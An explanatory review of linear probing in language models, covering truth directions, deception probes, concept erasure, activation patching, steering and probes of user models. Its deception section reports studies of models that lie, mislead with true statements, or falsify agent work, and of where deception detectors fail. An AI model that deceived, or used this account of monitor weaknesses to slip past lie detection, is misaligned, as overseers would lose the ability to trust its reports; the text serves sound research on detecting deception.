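$$2(g+q)\cdot\tau(g-q) = 2\tau\big(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2\big).$$

If $q$ is longer than $g$, true negated statements score below false ones and the AUROC falls towards 0. If the two are equally long, the probe performs at chance. If $g$ is longer, the probe transfers. When the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the $q$ terms cancel and leave $2g$.

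The pattern across layers fits this account. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for city statements is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are at right angles further on and line up in later layers, as they would if $g$ grew relative to $q$. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar change. Its probes for affirmative statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements. A researcher who chose the earliest layer with a near-perfect score on affirmative statements would therefore get a probe that classifies true negated statements as false.

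Probes also seem to transfer better in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested transfer to negated statements on six topics and reported success on none for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, so these counts show little about how well the probes worked.

### How much of the transfer could wording explain?

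Garg reanalysed Marks and Tegmark's results with text baselines, which are classifiers trained on short sequences of words and characters. On the sets that compare two numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the baselines reach 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than", so a probe trained and tested on one of these sets can hardly do better. For the transfer tests, Garg trained the baselines on the same sets as the probes and tested them on the new set without retraining. The table shows accuracy, with difference-of-means probes on two LLaMA-2 models.

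| Training statements | Test statements | Text baseline | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first result rules out wording as an explanation, since what the baseline learned about number words doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary. It does not rule out likelihood, because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 on the translations, and even Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text are accurate there. The second result is better evidence that the probes read truth, because on negated translations the true statements tend to be the less likely ones, and the truth probes are still right 96 to 99% of the time.

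In the last two rows, the baselines do worse than chance because their cues reverse. A number that makes a "larger than" statement true when it comes first makes a "smaller than" statement false, so a baseline that learned the cue perfectly gets every statement wrong. The 13B model's probe does almost as badly, which suggests that it too learned something about the size or position of the numbers. The larger model's probe is also not always more accurate; on negated cities, it is right 37% of the time, half as often as the smaller model's.

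Transfer is also harder outside simple statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained truth probes on several question-answering datasets for three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and a probe worked on another dataset only when its direction was similar to that of the probe trained there. The title is too strong, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart. The failed transfers are more convincing evidence against a single truth direction for every task.

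The way a model learns might lead it to represent something other than the truth of individual statements. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, because whether the text so far was true or false helped predict the next tokens. They found a matching pattern in pretrained language models. If truth directions arise this way, they may partly reflect how reliable a text has been so far, which usually, but not always, matches whether its next sentence is true.

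### From falsehood to deception

Researchers often want to use truth probes as lie detectors, but a statement can be false without being deceptive, or deceptive without being false. The shop's chatbot might write any of the following.

| What the chatbot writes | Known to be false | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Your parcel is on its way", although its records show the parcel as lost | yes | yes |
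| "I never saw any parcel", as a thief's line in a story the customer asked for | debatable | no |
| "Your parcel left us on Monday", which is true, without adding that it was lost on Tuesday | no | yes |
| "Delivery takes two days", from a page that is out of date | no | no |

A probe trained on messages like the first, with honest messages for contrast, can use either column. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers known falsehood as a possibly easier target than intent to deceive, but points out that the same difficulties return, because it is unclear whether role-play counts as knowing falsehood and the target still depends on what the model believes at that moment. Targeting falsehood also leaves out the third message. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some of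 them reliably deceive with statements that mislead without being false. A probe that reads only falsehood would not detect these statements.

Many deception probes follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses a version in which the training examples are statements of fact that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The researchers record activations at every token of the fact except the last five and fit a logistic probe at each layer. To score a new response, they average the probe's output over all its tokens, including any written reasoning. Their intuition is that the difference between the two kinds of example captures the model's "intent" to continue truthfully or deceptively. But the examples also differ in the instruction and in the kind of character the model has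 to play, so a probe could learn any of the three.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They conclude that the pairs capture deceptive intent and not particular content. Rewording the instruction does change the probe, but it would also do so if the probes read the role or the instruction. The same study reports that probes flagged responses that were not deceptive. Using a single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032. Using the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, but the researchers picked those probes after seeing the scores, so 0.108 is an upper limit. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that someone who knows the kind of deception in advance could get close to that limit.

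### Testing deception probes on other lies

A benchmark's labels determine which of these readings it can separate. In the Liars' Bench data used by *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This excludes honest mistakes, but a probe can still detect the instruction in the prompt instead of the lie, so the study also scores its probes on lies from other settings.

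Labels can also be wrong. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, examined the 150 scenarios of another benchmark, DeceptionBench. In 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt leaves out the fact the model is supposed to hide. One scenario asks the model to present a certificate for a $50,000 donation during a tax audit, but the fact that nobody made the donation appears only in the judge's notes. A model that presents the certificate is not knowingly deceiving anyone, so a probe is right not to flag it.

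In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believe. No prompt told these models to lie, and he checked their beliefs in their written reasoning. When a prompt did ask for lies, all four detectors improved with model capability across 31 open models. On the trained liars, the two activation probes and a detector based on the model's output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a language model that judged the written reasoning, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because he had chosen beliefs that show up in the reasoning. The probes may have done worse because they had been reading the request to lie, or because the training had changed how the models represent lying.

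Another precaution is to use transcripts whose text doesn't reveal the label. *Telling FIBS* (2026) takes multiple-choice questions that a model answers with the same letter ten times out of ten, then adds a hint that pressures it towards another letter. The study drops responses that mention the "answer key", which would reveal the label. A reader of the remaining transcripts can't tell whether the model believes its answer, so a probe that succeeds must be using something else. The weak point is again whether the labels match what the model believes, because it may take the hint as evidence and sincerely change its mind.

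Some probes fail only because their training data is narrow. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes on the Gemma 3 models failed when the writing style changed. Probes trained on more styles averaged an AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. This addresses style as a confound but doesn't show whether the probes can distinguish a lie from role-play.

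A probe with a very high AUROC can still be a poor detector when false alarms matter. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by software agents and found an AUROC of 0.979.

| Target | False-positive rate on neutral turns | Deceptive trajectories caught |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification | 1% | 18.9% |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 2% | 35.9% |

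The false-positive rate is per turn, while the last column counts whole trajectories, the full records of an agent's work on a task. If a monitor flagged a trajectory whenever any turn crossed the threshold, and errors were independent, a harmless 20-turn trajectory would be flagged 33% of the time at the 2% setting. The probe also can't have read the agent's intent, because Gemini produced the trajectories and the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the same text afterwards. The probe found a sign of falsification in GLM-4.7-Flash's activations, and a classifier that sees only the text might find it too.

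A probe for lies should also detect them better than asking the model whether its statements are truthful. Anthropic reports on its alignment blog that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not reached an average AUROC of 0.82, including on lies they had been trained to tell. The best technique it tried, asking a model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88.

### What a transfer test can exclude

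If a probe still works on new data where a cue no longer goes with the label, that cue can't be the whole explanation for the probe's success. Cues that still go with the label could be. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that all their statements are uncontroversial, so none of their tests can separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "easy to verify". Common misconceptions would help separate "true" from "commonly believed", since they are false but widely believed. But if the probe scored a misconception as true, it might be reading popularity, or the model might hold the misconception. Telling these apart requires labels for what the model believes, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for producing them.

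If a probe scores an AUROC near 0 on new texts, with enough test examples, it reads something whose relation to the label has reversed. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the model may not compute the property for the new texts or may represent it along another direction. If a new probe fitted to those texts succeeds, the property is decodable there and the old probe's direction was too specific to its training data.

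Researchers can then add the new texts to the training set, as Marks and Tegmark did with negations and Kumar did with styles. This removes one cue at a time, and the added texts can no longer be used to test for that cue. The next test needs texts that break the correlation in a way not found in the training set.

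## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can read exactly the intended property even if the model doesn't use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this by training models on a task in which the property could not help. The models, small networks that are now dated, had to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. From about 393,000 such pairs, the researchers kept the 70,000 or so in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this set, it can't help a model choose an answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell past from present in other sentences.

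The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for one of the models, where guessing would give 50.

| Model's word vectors | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Learned during the task | 63.8 | 63.1 |

Probes decode tense as well from the model whose task didn't require it as from the model whose task did. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but some remains without them. The probes' test sentences shared no verbs with their training sentences, so memorised words don't explain the scores.

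In a second experiment, the models had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c", irrelevant to the answer, at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the model's vectors were smaller. A network with spare capacity can apparently encode information that its task doesn't require.

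A decodable property counts as used only if changing it inside the model changes what the model does. A model can use a property for one behaviour and not for another. For example, a chatbot could use the presence of a complaint to choose its tone but ignore it when deciding on a refund. Researchers test for use by removing the property, copying it from another run or adding more of it.

### Removing a property by projection

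If a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at that task. The basic tool is a projection, which removes the part of an activation $h$ that lies along a probe's direction $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

In the earlier table of messages to the shop, the direction (3, 1) gave the held-out complaint at (3, 2) a score of 11. The squared length of (3, 1) is 10, so the projection subtracts 1.1 times (3, 1) and leaves (−0.3, 0.9). The new score is 3·(−0.3) + 0.9 = 0.

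One projection is often not enough, because another direction may still separate the classes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeat it:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that this classifier's directions are gone.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and continue until none beats the most common label by more than one percentage point.
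4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how much its performance drops.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, with word prediction as the behaviour. BERT could see the word it had to name, so its accuracy was 94% before any directions were removed. The random control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

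| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
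| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes can read where phrases start and end from BERT's activations, but removing that information does not hurt the model's performance. BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer, but it doesn't seem to need it at the layer where it was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property affected performance.

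The random control is essential because BERT's activations have only 768 components. Removing information about grammatical relations lowers word prediction accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowers it almost as much. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer, which should restore accuracy if the removal took only the property. Accuracy was restored for the 12 tags, but after the removal of grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so the projections had removed other useful information too.

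### Removing as little as possible

The shop's six fitting messages show why repeated projection removes so much. The direction (2, −1) separates them perfectly. Once it is projected out, the complaints lie at 1, 2 and 1.8 times (1, 2), and the other messages at 1, 0.4 and 0.4 times (1, 2). A new classifier can still rank the complaint higher in eight of the nine pairs, with a tie in the ninth. A second projection would remove the only remaining direction and make every activation zero.

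Projecting out the difference-of-means direction, (3, 1), works in one step. Both classes then average (−0.2, 0.6), and the AUROC along the remaining direction is exactly 0.5. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better on any convex loss than one that ignores the activations if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Convex losses include the one used for logistic probes.

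Many transformations make the means equal. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

$W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The method then subtracts the result from the original activation. The formula applies these matrices to each activation's difference from the average, so every message ends up with the average score instead of zero. In the shop example, where the rescaling happens to make no difference, the method moves the complaint at (3, 2) to (2.4, 1.8), which scores 9. This activation is more typical than the one plain projection produces, which scores 0, because the six messages used for fitting score between 1 and 17.

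In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with both kinds of erasure. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between the class's mean and the mean of the rest. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the random control in brackets.

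| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With repeated projection, the random control did more damage than the real removal in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. The other two methods pass the control every time. Their results also suggest a much smaller effect, with BERT's performance falling by 23 to 29 percentage points when the 45 tags are removed, compared with 82 in the original study.

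The random control is easier to pass here than it looks. Mean projection removes 45 directions for the 45 tags. In activations with 768 components, 45 random directions account for only about 6% of the variance on average, but the directions between class means can account for far more. A stricter control would match both the number of directions removed and how much the removal changes the activations.

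Even exact erasure has two limits. The first is that it guarantees only that linear classifiers fail. In the parcels and zips example, the complaints and the other messages already have the same mean activation, so LEACE would leave them unchanged, but the model's next layer could still tell them apart.

The second limit is that erasing a property can damage others correlated with it. In the earlier case, half the messages are complaints, and 90% of complaints and 10% of other messages are angry. Suppose that an activation has one component that is 1 for complaints and another that is 1 for angry messages. Anger predicts complaints, so erasing every linear trace of complaints must change the anger component too. LEACE lowers it from 1 to 0.6 for an angry complaint and raises it from 0 to 0.4 for a calm message that isn't a complaint. If the chatbot apologises whenever a customer is angry,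 the erasure might stop the apologies even though the chatbot never used the complaint component. Restoring the correct complaint labels and retraining the output layer wouldn't necessarily reveal this, since the layer could use the labels to work out who is probably angry.

### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching keeps the activations closer to those the model normally produces. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as "The zip broke" and "The zip held", and records the activations. The researcher then runs the second input again, replacing its activation at one layer and token position with the one from the first input. If the model now apologises for the zip, something in the copied activation caused the apology.

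That something need not be the property of interest. The whole activation also contains the word "broke" and anything else that differs between the two messages. To test a probe's direction, the researcher can copy only the part along it. With $h_A$ from the first run and $h_B$ from the second, the patched activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + \frac{w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

In the shop example, $h_A$ is the complaint at (3, 2), which scores 11, and $h_B$ is the ordinary message at (1, 1), which scores 4. The scores differ by 7, so the patch adds 0.7 times (3, 1) to $h_B$, giving (3.1, 1.7). This activation has the complaint's score but otherwise matches the ordinary message. A control patch copies an equally large difference along a random direction.

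A successful patch shows that later layers respond to the difference at that point. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance after erasure, because general damage to the model would rarely produce the specific behaviour of the other run. But the direction may mix complaints with anger, and the model may respond only to the anger. The inputs in each pair therefore need to differ as little as possible, as they do in a probe's test sets.

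### Steering and the tasks a model chooses

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Steering doesn't need a second input, but the result can fall outside the range of normal activations. Adding three times (3, 1) to the complaint at (3, 2) gives (12, 5), which scores 41, while the highest score among the messages used to fit the probe was 17. Strange replies at that strength might only show how the model handles activations that never otherwise occur.

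*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report on Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, uses both steering and the usual control. The model repeatedly chose between pairs of tasks, and the researcher turned these choices into a preference score for each of 10,000 tasks. A linear probe predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.86. When an instruction made the model love or hate a topic such as cheese, the change in the probe's score for tasks on that topic correlated at 0.95 with the change in the model's choices.

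For the causal test, the researcher added the probe's direction at the tokens describing task A and subtracted it at those describing task B. The test used 300 pairs of tasks in which the model chose A between 20% and 80% of the time. At a strength of 3% of the activations' length, steering changed the probability of choosing A by about 17%. A random direction of the same length changed it by −0.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Beyond a strength of 5%, the model's answers stopped being coherent, so the researcher couldn't test whether the effect would grow with stronger steering.

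This is evidence that the model's choices respond to the direction, but the effect is modest, and the researcher picked pairs where the choice was easy to change. Some pairs were close to even only because the model tended to choose whichever task came first. A reader suggested that the direction might represent what the answer is likely to be about instead of how much the model prefers a task. The researcher replied that the probe was trained on single tasks, with no choice between them. That makes the reader's explanation less likely for the probe, but adding the direction to task A could still make A more prominent without making it more attractive.

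The result also depended on where the researcher steered. When the model rated single tasks, steering at the task's tokens had no noticeable effect, but steering at the marker that begins the model's turn raised or lowered the ratings in two of the three answer formats. Testing only the task's tokens would have shown no causal role in ratings.

### When steering changes nothing

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a direction that a probe can read accurately but that appears to control nothing. They studied the realisation effect, in which people who gamble or invest tend to take more risk after a paper loss, which they could still win back, and less after a realised loss, which is settled.

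Walsh and Barkett used 756 matched pairs of prompts to compute a difference-of-means direction separating realised from paper outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The realised version scored higher in 91% of the validation pairs, and in 81% of pairs where the prompts asked for a bet or an investment decision. They then steered along the direction on 648 of these prompts, where the model had to name a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

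Pushing towards "realised" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength, and pushing towards "paper" raised it by 12. The median change was zero for both wager and risk at every strength. Differences in the probe's score within a pair of prompts didn't predict differences in the wager either (correlation 0.07).

These results show clearly that a good readout doesn't guarantee control by steering, but they are weaker evidence that Gemma doesn't use the information. As a check, Gemma also had to label each scenario "realised" or "paper", which should be the easiest behaviour to steer. Strong steering in one direction raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14% to 20%, and equally strong steering in the other direction lowered it to 12%. Even without steering, only 52% of the labels were right, and a mistake in the prompts repeated some of the instructions.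 Since steering barely changed the answers to a direct question about the property, its failure to change wagers is little evidence that the property doesn't matter for them.

Walsh and Barkett argue that the push being too weak can't explain the result, because even a weak push should have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed. But if the push was too weak to matter, the measured effects would be only noise, which can have the same sign both times. Their data on ordinary behaviour also combine 25 models, so they don't establish that this Gemma model's wagers depend on whether a loss is realised. If its wagers don't depend on that, there was no effect for the direction to mediate.

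The experiment changed only one layer, at the last token, so other layers or positions may still hold the same information. If a later layer reacts when either of two copies signals a complaint, erasing one copy changes nothing, although erasing both would. Similarly, when Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could largely read them again, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers may have rebuilt the tags from nonlinear traces or from the identity of the words.

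The layer where a probe does best can also be the wrong place to intervene. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the tags did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read them accurately only in the last layers. As with a failed probe, a null result is therefore more convincing if the researcher has tried other layers and positions and the same procedure works on a property the model is known to use. Later layers can recover an erased property, so *LEACE* proposes erasing it at every layer in turn. This leaves fewer places for the information to survive, but makes the erasure more likely to damage something else.

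### Features that feed the probe and features that feed the output

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, which reproduce each MLP's output as a sum of a small number of features. It then traces which features contribute most to the probe's score and which contribute most to the logit of the next token, the number that the model converts into that token's probability.

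This gives three sets of features, which matter only for the probe, only for the output, or for both. The researchers removed each set in turn on 50 prompts per concept. The table shows the probe's average score in Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the model's top next token changed.

| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
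|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity and sentiment, removing the probe-only features greatly lowers the probe's score without changing any top token. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and generating text depend on separable mechanisms. They found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B, except for truthfulness, where the probe was right only 55% of the time and had too few features to test.

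Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the features. A feature counts as probe-only because the tracing found that it had little influence on the output, so removing it should have little effect there. The output-only sets are also larger, with about 300 to 540 features compared with 130 to 200 in the probe-only sets, and the experiment had no control that removed the same number of random features.

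The results for the shared features are harder to reconcile with separate mechanisms. Removing these features lowers the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only features does. For truthfulness, removing them lowers the score by 93% and changes the next token on two thirds of the prompts. So the truthfulness probe depends heavily on features that the model also uses to choose its next token, although their role in that choice may not be to represent truth.

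Checking only the next token can also miss ways the model uses a feature. The shop's chatbot might begin every reply with "Thank" and offer any refund in the second sentence. Removing the features for complaints would then leave the first token unchanged but could still stop the chatbot from offering a refund.

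## Can a probe show whom the model takes its audience to be?

A chatbot may answer a doctor differently from a teenager, or a customer differently from a program that grades its replies. If researchers could read from the activations whom a model takes its reader to be, they could check whether that changes its behaviour. Most of the evidence so far concerns traits of users in ordinary chats, such as age and gender.

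### Probes for the user's traits

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They probed LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, now an old model, for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They couldn't find real conversations labeled with these traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat generate 13,900 synthetic ones. Each prompt gave the imagined user a trait, such as being male, and asked for a conversation that reflected it.

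They trained two sets of logistic probes on these conversations. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at its last token. For the control probes, which they meant to use for steering, they took the activation at the end of the user's message. The reading probes were right for 94 to 98% of held-out conversations and the control probes for 91 to 96%.

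The reading probes' scores are harder to interpret because the added sentence prompts the model to name the trait, which may lead it to infer something it wouldn't have inferred while answering an ordinary request. The control probes don't have this problem.

Chen and colleagues also found that the reading probes generally became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But the added sentence ends with the same token in every conversation, so that token's activation contains no information about the user before the first layer, and attention has to bring it in. Accuracy would therefore rise from the first layers even if attention brought in only a record of the words the user had typed.

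### Steering towards another user

The steering results are better evidence that the model uses these directions. For each trait, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice while they added a probe's direction at layers 20 to 29, once towards each of two contrasting groups, such as women and men. They then asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its group, which guessing would get right about half the time.

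| Trait | Control probes | Reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% |

The control probes are slightly worse at reading all four traits and better at steering them. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the control probes at a point where the model was preparing to answer many different requests, rather than to name a trait.

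Some of the changes would be hard for a user to notice. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

These results don't settle what the directions represent. Pushing towards "female" could change the hair advice because the model now takes the user to be a woman, or because the push makes all text associated with women more likely. Asking about someone else, such as the user's brother, would help distinguish these explanations. If the same push also changes the advice on how he should style his hair, the direction isn't specific to the user.

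### What the wording gives away

Garg trained a text classifier on the same conversations, using only short sequences of words and characters. The table compares its accuracy with that of the probes. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy when trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMA-2-Chat's. The released data has no LLaMA-2-Chat conversations for education.

| Trait | Text classifier | Text classifier, user's messages only | Reading probe | Control probe | Text classifier, new generating model |
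|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the text classifier's 95% interval, and every control probe scores below the text classifier. The probes' accuracy is therefore no evidence that LLaMA-2-Chat has a model of its user. It isn't evidence against one either, because the traits are so obvious in the conversations that even a probe that read such a model could hardly score higher than the text classifier.

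Some of the cues may have little to do with the traits. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 guess each user's traits from the text, and it agreed with the assigned label for 88% of conversations on age, 93% on gender and 95% on socioeconomic status. They gave no figure for education because GPT-4 couldn't determine it unless the chat stated it. Yet Garg's classifier gets education right 97% of the time. Unlike GPT-4, it was trained on the labels, so it could learn how GPT-3.5 tends to portray a user with little schooling, whether or not real people write that way. The lower scores in the last column also suggest that part of the cue is the generating model's style, although the two models may have chosen different topics too.

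Switching the generating model would also be a fairer test for the probes, because it leaves them more room to outperform the text classifier. For gender, the classifier falls 24 points short of a perfect score after the switch, compared with 8 in the original test. Garg reports no probe scores for this switch.

Garg writes that testing for a user model would require data in which the wording does not cue the trait. But if nothing in the text revealed the trait, there would be no headroom either. The texts have to use the same words whatever the trait is, and determine the trait through how those words relate to one another.

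### Taking the labels from the model

Chen and colleagues' labels record which user the generating model had to portray. LLaMA-2-Chat may take some of those users for someone else, and a probe for what the model believes should then disagree with the label. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, take their labels from the model itself. Their method uses two copies of one model and leaves the weights of both unchanged:

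1. Give the model a conversation and a multiple-choice question about the user. Record the probability $b$ of each answer, averaged over several orderings of the options.
2. Take the activation $h$ at the end of the conversation in the first copy, and compress it with a matrix $A$ to 128 numbers, $v = Ah$.
3. Give the second copy the question without the conversation, and add $Bv$ to its activation, where $B$ is another matrix.
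4. Train $A$ and $B$ so that the second copy's answer probabilities, $\hat b$, come close to $b$.

The training minimises the average over conversations and questions of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\Vert\, \hat b) = \sum_k b_k \log \frac{b_k}{\hat b_k},$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. The sum is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second copy gives each 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322, or about 0.28 bits. The second copy never receives the conversation, so anything it knows about the user must come through the 128 numbers.

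Holmov and colleagues trained this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. Their questions cover 13 attributes, including continent, gender, education and how much the user trusts AI. They chose the attributes and possible answers in advance, so the method finds which answer the model represents for each attribute but can't find attributes they left out.

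Holmov and colleagues checked the 128 numbers in two ways. First, they trained linear probes on the numbers to predict the model's own top answer. These probes came within 4% of probes trained on the full activations, which have 32 times as many components. As a lower reference point, they also trained probes on random vectors. That comparison doesn't show how well the words of the conversation alone would predict the model's answers, so it can't replace a text baseline.

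As a second check, they steered the models with difference-of-means directions for 86 changes, such as from "male" to "female", and measured how often the multiple-choice answer flipped to match. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering through the 128 numbers flipped 78% of answers. A direction computed from the full activations flipped 21%, and a random one flipped 13%. The advantage over the full activations was smaller on the other two models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

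This steering is not very selective. On Llama, it also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes. Some of that may be reasonable, since a model that changes its view of a user's education might also change its view of their income. The test also favours the method, because Holmov and colleagues trained $B$ to change answers to this kind of question. Changes in ordinary replies are better evidence that the model uses what the method extracts. In their examples, steering changed a story's protagonist and a film recommendation. They also report that changing the model's view of the user's intent can change whether it refuses the same harmful request.

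Their comparison with an earlier kind of probe shows how much the training data matters. They trained the earlier kind on prompts that open with an explicit statement about the user, followed by an unrelated task. The table gives macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common answers equally.

| Model | Trained on explicit statements, tested on explicit | Trained on explicit statements, tested on natural | Belief self-distillation, tested on explicit | Belief self-distillation, tested on natural |
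|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The probes trained on explicit statements, such as "I am a doctor", score almost perfectly on prompts of the same form, but their scores fall by more than half on natural conversations. They probably learned to recognise the statements themselves. A near-perfect score on such statements is therefore weak evidence that a probe would recognise a doctor who never mentions being one.

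### Readers that answer in words

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, where researchers insert the examined model's activations. Someone could ask the oracle who the user seems to be without first choosing attributes, such as age or profession, and training a probe for each.

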